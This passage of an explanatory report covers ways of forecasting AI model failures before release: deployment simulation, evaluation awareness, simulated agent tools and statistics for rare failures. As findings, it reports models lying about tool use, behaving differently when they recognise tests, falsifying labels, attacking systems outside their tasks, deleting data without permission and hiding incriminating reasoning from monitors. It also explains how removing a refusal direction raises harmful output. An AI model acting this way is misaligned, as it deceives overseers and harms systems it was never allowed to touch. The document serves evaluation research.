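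The hard prompts did worse partly because those about extremism had stopped being informative. No model failed any of them, so they predicted no change in all three releases, and the researchers counted each prediction as an error. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Among the original 13 cases, the simulation was right and the hard prompts wrong five times, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a result that one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. Without extremism, only two such cases remain, and that result would occur 25% of the time. The simulation is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than the original scores of 92% and 54% suggest.

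In one of the remaining errors, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A model can get worse at cases that were hard for its predecessors while getting better at the more ordinary cases that make up most of its use.

### Predicting how common a failure will be

A forecast of the rate itself is harder to get right. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20 categories.

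| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
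| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled in real use, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

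OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of failure rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, all five errors of more than twofold were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

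The simplest alternative is to assume that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the old one. The simulation did not beat this assumption overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers scored a forecast p by how improbable it made the outcome. If K of N replies failed, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. For a rare failure with an observed rate q, a forecast p₁ beats another forecast p₂ by about q ln(p₁/p₂) − (p₁ − p₂). For calculator hacking, with rates per 100,000, the assumption of no change wins by about 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) − 9.3, or roughly 56 points. For extremism, the simulation wins by little more than one point, because the score gives common failures far more weight.

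Three categories therefore almost entirely determine the total. The simulation lost about 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, gained 97 on lying about tools, and lost five on the other 17 categories combined. The result is too close, and depends on too few categories, to establish that either method is better.

The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterwards puts an assumption of no change at a disadvantage.

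The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The published results use the revised set, so the forecasts were blind but did not all precede the release. The March forecasts were not significantly better than forecasts from the hard prompts or from assuming no change. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes in their calculations, both of which had favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the revised forecasts of the rates were still better than those from the hard prompts, but the difference was only just significant.

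### Finding failures that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's existing tests did not look for it. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release using earlier conversations from GPT-5. An automated search of the simulated replies found the new behaviour, so this method would have revealed it before release. Conversations that predate a failure can therefore trigger it, if users were already making the kind of request that brings it out.

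For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had calculated in advance that a failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% probability of occurring fewer than ten times. If the search finds every failure that occurs at least ten times, it would almost certainly have found one that common. But only one success supports that assumption, the discovery of calculator hacking, which was a relatively common failure.

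### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, which is a covariate shift, or because the simulated model doesn't behave as it would in the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own real conversations. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the rate in use. Then

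F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

F and S come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so F/S reflects only the change in conversations. S and R involve the same model and the same users, so S/R reflects only the difference between the simulated and real environments. These two errors can offset each other. If the change in conversations doubles a forecast and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

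The environment contributed more than changed traffic to the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore explain at most that much of the calculator-hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from ChatGPT's own and which they have since replaced.

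This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, so comparing them doesn't show how much the traffic would change after a bigger upgrade.

Newer conversations also seem to make better forecasts. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more between weeks of a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during this time, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

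Another remedy is to simulate two models and compare their rates. If the simulated environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels when one is divided by the other. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it had its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the previous one, GPT-5.5, continue the same kind of conversations. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and hide its uncertainty about 10% less often. OpenAI counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for testing several categories, so if ten categories had no real change, one would still appear significant on average.

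OpenAI could not say how accurate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 had been because it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. A forecast is useful as a check only if the developer can repeat the same measurement after release.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests can themselves create a distribution shift. A model may recognise that it is being tested from cues such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. This ability or tendency is called evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. If evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, even a test on familiar subjects does little to predict how the model will behave in real use.

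Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using conversations with GPT-5.2, the model under test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about grading or oversight. The table gives percentages.

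| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

On all the traditional tests, including two of OpenAI's private ones, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs as tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved users trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

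The first column measures what a model can work out when asked, not what it thinks about while doing a task. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every AIME question as a test but seldom reasoned about grading while solving one. Alignment tests are more concerning because the model's reasoning often mentioned the test, and a monitor more often judged that this had influenced the model's decisions.

The close match between real and simulated conversations was found in the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model that continues another model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

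Real use can also look like a test. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models sometimes mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. This happens in both real and simulated use. Removing every such cue would therefore make a simulation less realistic.

Evaluation awareness has become a bigger obstacle with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which a model could falsify data labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either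 direction, given the high level of awareness and the limited time for testing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found even more signs of evaluation awareness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite difficulty: its tests found serious misbehaviour that may not carry over to real use. It gave Astra simulated cybersecurity puzzles in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra carried out attacks outside the puzzle, such as trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the result is much weaker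 evidence of danger in the real world. But the institute also notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the text of the conversation, but an agent's next action also depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation. An evaluator usually can't restore all of these, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

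Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent under test issues a command, this simulator writes what the tool would have returned. Left to invent everything, it is unconvincing, so they gave it four kinds of help:

- **The original conversation.** If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any error.
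- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator has a copy in an isolated environment, where it can run commands that don't need the network.
- **A database of past commands and results.** This gives examples of what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change anything.

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex. To measure realism, they showed a judging model two endings of the same task in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. This is related to the two-sample test described earlier. If the judge can't tell the endings apart, it will choose the simulated one half the time. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds.

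A score near 50% means that this judge could not tell the endings apart, but a better judge might. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the simulated endings won 42% and 42.6% of the time, respectively. OpenAI also included only tasks for which it could recover the full state of the code. The first kind of help is least useful when the new agent takes a very different route from the old one, and new failures may be especially likely in those cases.

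Forecasts for agents have had some success. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. In a later simulation of 54,218 tasks, monitors flagged actions of this severity in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's, or 53% fewer.

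Evaluation awareness makes that fall harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Those conversations came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between Astra and those models rather than flaws in the simulation. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, though this doesn't rule out unstated awareness in the remaining tasks.

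The monitors also depend on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. A model that writes down fewer of these thoughts will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. This matters more for quiet deception than for obviously destructive actions, which monitors can often recognise without the reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

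Outside evaluators can't repeat these studies, because OpenAI's conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, could be used instead. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

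The procedure is the same, except that the new model writes the last reply in WildChat conversations. With about 100,000 conversations for each of three models, Williams and colleagues found that the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. For a given failure, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish rare failures from common ones, but not to choose reliably between two similar models.

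Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. If the forecast from WildChat is 10 failures per 100,000, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110. GPT-5.1 did show calculator hacking when tested on WildChat, at a rate similar to the one in real use, even though the WildChat conversations predate the failure by more than a year.

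Outsiders also can't see a commercial model's full reasoning, which the graders used to judge lies and other misalignment. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for these categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for hidden uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the model's doubts in its reasoning.

WildChat is weakest at predicting failures related to agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of failure that seemed most related to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. That figure must have been calculated differently from the average of 3.6, because six of the eight misalignment categories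 belong to this group and no error factor can be less than one. It is therefore stronger evidence that WildChat does worse on these failures than of the size of the gap. The comparison also used ordinary ChatGPT conversations as the standard. Failures in Codex, where agents do most of their work, would probably be even harder to predict.

### Agreement with a test of high-stakes behaviour

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, but was not given a list of what to look for. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that makes up long conversations to draw out deception, attempts to escape oversight and other high-stakes misbehaviour.

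Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings were nearly the same. They put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973. This is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday exchanges, and Petri's conversations are designed to be unlike them.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two readings. The optimistic one is that models have a general tendency to behave well or badly, in both minor and serious matters. This would resemble the results for image classifiers, where accuracy on familiar data often predicted accuracy on shifted data. An evaluator could then learn something about rare, high-stakes behaviour from easy-to-run tests on ordinary conversations.

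The other reading is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or giving in to users too easily. Both tests would then be measuring the same common failures, and their agreement would not be evidence about high-stakes ones. Ranking the models by Petri's most serious findings alone would help to decide between the two readings. If that ranking no longer matched WildChat's, the second reading would be the better explanation.

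The agreement may also be partly due to when the models were released. Scores on both tests followed a similar trend over release dates, and two measures that both change with time will rank older and newer models similarly even if they are otherwise unrelated. Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove this effect, but 11 models are too few for that.

The judge was also an OpenAI model, and it may have been biased towards models trained to OpenAI's own rules. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, gave almost the same ranking but could share that bias.

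### What past conversations can't contain

Deployment simulation estimates how often a new model will fail on last month's requests, but users may ask for different things once a model can do more. If a new model can manage a company's accounts for a week, people will ask it to, but old conversations won't include that request because nobody would have bothered to ask a less capable model. New products also change what people ask for. In September 2026 OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots, and conversations with a chatbot that waits for each message are a poor guide to what such an agent will face.

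These requests never occur in the distribution being sampled, so a larger sample doesn't help. Williams and colleagues say that readers should not take their good results as evidence about such step changes. An evaluator has to imagine the new use and build a test for it instead.

In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, monitors flagged severe misbehaviour in 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. OpenAI also gave the model especially hard cybersecurity puzzles with a tempting shortcut, attacking a nearby system outside the task. At the highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, it made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on similar puzzles. The puzzles were deliberately extreme, so the 55.4% rate is not a forecast for ordinary use, nor is the 0.135% rate a forecast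 for a model stuck on an impossible task.

Simulations also can't reliably detect very rare failures, even when the requests that cause them are in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Evaluators can sample more of the risky conversations and correct for this statistically, but only if they know which conversations are risky.

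The published studies break failures down by type, such as harassment or lying about tools, but not by how unusual the conversation was. If OpenAI scored each sampled conversation for its distance from the post-training data, it could calculate what share of failures occurs in unfamiliar conditions. This would directly test the claim that most failures happen there, at least for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

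## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Deployment simulation can't reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages happens 100 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily. An evaluator can still put an upper limit on the rate of such failures and, with stronger assumptions, estimate it.

### When a test finds no failures

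Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases and an evaluator runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, n tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

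If a model gets through 100,000 conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the next 10 million conversations would contain about 300 failures.

To show that a model's failure rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs 300,000 conversations without a failure. A model with a true rate of one in 300,000, a third of that limit, has only a 37% chance of passing this test.

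The rule also applies to part of a sample, using the number of cases in that part. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, gives the example of patients of a particular age or sex. If 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations were unusual, the upper limit on the failure rate in those conversations is 0.3%, or 100 times the overall limit. A model with no failures in the whole sample could therefore still have a much higher failure rate in unfamiliar conditions.

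The tests must also be independent, and the grader must notice every failure. Suppose the evaluator graded 100,000 replies from 10,000 conversations, and the replies in each conversation were either all right or all wrong. The evaluator then has only 10,000 independent tests, and the limit rises to 3 in 10,000. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that treating a cautious upper limit as an estimate may backfire when the limit goes into further calculations. For example, suppose an evaluator looks for 20 kinds of failure in 100,000 conversations and finds none. Adding the 20 separate limits of 3 in 100,000 gives 60 in 100,000, but the test supports a limit of 3 in 100,000 for all 20 kinds together.

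The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate instead. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution representing what is already known about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Priors meant to represent no knowledge can give different estimates. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about one in 100,000, and another common choice gives half that. A prior based on earlier models' failure rates contains more information, but it will mislead if the new model behaves differently.

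### The distance needed to show that driverless cars are safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

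n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so R is 0.9999999891. With C at 95%, the formula gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. The cars' safety is therefore much easier to measure after widespread release than before.

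The 275 million miles must include no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. By the same calculation, if a chatbot fails once in a million conversations, a developer has to grade about 96 million conversations to estimate that rate equally precisely.

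Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to RAND's figure, but the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that any software update or change in the cars' surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. The human death rate used as the benchmark is also uncertain, because it varies with many factors. Updates create the same difficulty for developers of language models, because even after a long record of safe conversations, a model's successor may respond differently to the same requests.

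### Testing unusual cases more often

In a random sample of 10,000, a type of conversation that makes up 1% of use appears about 100 times. To learn more about that type, an evaluator can test it more often and then correct for the imbalance. The numbers below are invented.

| | Ordinary | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 99% | 1% |
| Tests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 1 | 50 |
| Failure rate | 0.02% | 1% |

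To estimate the prevalence, the evaluator multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of use and adds the results:

0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.03%

Pooling the tests would give 51 failures in 10,000, or 0.51%. This is 17 times too high, because half of the tests were of unusual cases, which make up only 1% of use.

Another way to calculate this is to weight each test by its group's share of use divided by the group's share of the tests. An ordinary test gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and an unusual one gets 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 51 failures then count as 1.98 + 50 × 0.02 = 2.98 failures in 10,000 tests, again about 0.03%.

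The correction is only as good as the shares of use. If unusual cases are really 5% of use, the estimate more than doubles:

0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.07%

If unusual cases rise from 1% to 5% of use, their share of all failures also rises, from 34% to 72%, even though the test results are the same. The claim that most failures happen in unfamiliar conditions is therefore false at 1% and true at 5%.

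The evaluator can estimate the shares by sorting a random sample of real conversations, without running the new model or grading any replies. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are unusual, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for sorting mistakes. If a sorting program recognises just one in five unusual conversations, the estimated share will be 1% when the true share is 5%.

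Testing unusual cases more often doesn't always improve the overall estimate. In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from having only one failure among the ordinary tests. One failure in 5,000 tests is compatible with a true rate from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so the overall rate could be between about 0.01% and 0.12%. The estimate's standard error is 0.020 percentage points, compared with 0.017 for 10,000 conversations chosen at random. The best split would have been about 9,300 ordinary tests and 700 unusual ones, with a standard error of 0.015.

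If ordinary cases never failed, the evaluator could run all 10,000 tests on unusual ones. The standard error would then be 0.001 points, a tenth of what random sampling would give. Oversampling unusual cases therefore improves the overall estimate most when nearly all failures occur in those cases. An evaluator who doesn't know this in advance can run a small random test first and use the results to decide how to divide the tests between ordinary and unusual cases.

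Weighting cannot correct for a type of conversation that the test leaves out entirely. If 0.5% of users speak a language that appears in neither group, the estimate excludes any failures in their conversations.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Weighting also works for a model's replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They sample replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model is to write it. This technique is importance sampling, and the estimate is

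(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judging model labels reply i harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives reply i probability p(xᵢ), and the less safe version gives it probability q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model replies harmfully once in 10,000 times and the less safe version does so once in ten, with the same mix of harmful replies. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples from the less safe version, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies.

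The researchers made the less safe version by first comparing the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal, which they partly removed from the model's activity while it wrote its reply. Removing more of this direction makes harmful replies more common, but it also makes the modified model less like the original.

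A large difference between the two versions makes the estimate unreliable, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the two versions differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, all in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. A few replies with huge weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the two versions' token probabilities, or by using the less safe version to generate only the first few tokens and the original model to generate the rest. They used a tenth of the prompts to find the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

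One study tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely reply, it helped with 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 replies to each request were sampled at random, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These shares depend heavily on the judge that labels replies as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

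Estimates from importance sampling generally agreed with those from these large direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. Lower estimates are harder to check because even at one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 replies contains only one failure on average. The comparison also left out requests for which the direct sample contained no failures. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

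The estimate can also be badly wrong if the less safe version seldom fails in one of the ways the original does. Suppose the original has two kinds of harmful reply, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The less safe version gives the first kind 10% of the time and the second once in a million replies. Nearly every run of 500 samples will contain only the first kind of harmful reply, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About one run in 2,000 will contain a reply of the second kind, with a weight of 100, and will give an estimate above 20%. These rare high estimates make the average over many runs correct.

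The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. The researchers tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering, although they describe how to extend it to reasoning and longer conversations.

Each of these probabilities covers a model's possible replies to one fixed prompt, and slightly rewording the prompt can change it enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of helping with a request about spreading xenophobia was roughly one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In 100 replies to each of 100 requests, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

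To estimate prevalence, an evaluator therefore has to average over prompts from real use, but a sample of these can miss rare prompts that account for most failures. Suppose 0.1% of prompts have a 28% failure probability and the rest have a probability of one in 10 million. The prevalence is then about 0.028%, almost all of it from the rare prompts. A random sample of 2,000 prompts has a 14% chance of containing none of the rare prompts. The evaluator would then estimate the prevalence at one in 10 million, nearly 3,000 times too low, even with a perfect estimate for every prompt in the sample.

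Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst prompt in a larger set. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Estimating F from 30% of the rewordings gave accurate predictions for the other 70%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same requests appeared on both sides, and entirely new requests would be a harder test. The formula also gives a probability of zero whenever no prompt in the smaller set exceeds τ, so predicting worse prompts than any seen so far requires a further assumption.

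### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that the riskiest prompts follow a regular pattern that continues beyond the test set. They call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
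2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of all prompts that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability. The result is a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

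Under this assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least e⁻¹⁶ (about one in 9 million) and the top 0.1% have at least e⁻⁸ (about one in 3,000). Here −ln p halves from 16 to 8, so the forecast is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and e⁻², or 14%, for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have found no failures.

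Small errors grow as the line is extended. If the figure for the top 0.1% had been e⁻⁹ instead of e⁻⁸, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 5.8% instead of 14%. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but it still depends on a few extreme prompts.

The main experiments concerned dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote up to 100,000 prompts on each topic. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence that contained the information. They made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

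For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku used actual replies and counted those that contained a key piece of the information. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%. These are old models, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

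A behaviour can be likely to occur across many prompts even when the riskiest prompt is very unlikely to produce it. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce the behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i.

All of these forecasts are for new prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. In the main experiments, a model wrote the test prompts to extract dangerous information, so the results don't show how often real users would obtain it. A developer could apply the method to a random sample of real conversations, but the forecast would still assume that future users behave like past ones. Jones and colleagues did not test the method under distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt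 their prompts to the model.

The method can also fail without any shift. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a new kind of jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, and the other prompts' scores contain no information about it. The line predicts how risk grows as ordinary attempts accumulate, so it can miss a rare prompt that works in a different way.

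### Approaching a severe failure in steps

Subset simulation, a method from engineering, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one reply in ten is longer than 900 tokens, and one in ten of *those* is longer than 1,700, then one reply in 100 is longer than 1,700. In general, if F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are ever more severe events, each contained in the one before,

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

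Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to language models with a method called RareTrap. They studied two failures that waste computing power, replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. For long replies, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each reply.
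2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, keeping only changes for which the reply still reaches the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.

Each threshold multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If t thresholds come before the target, and a share s of the last 1,000 replies reach the target, the estimate is 0.1ᵗ × s.

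For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 replies. An ordinary random sample of that size would contain about one reply that long, too few for a good estimate. RareTrap needs only the model's replies, so outside evaluators can use it on commercial models.

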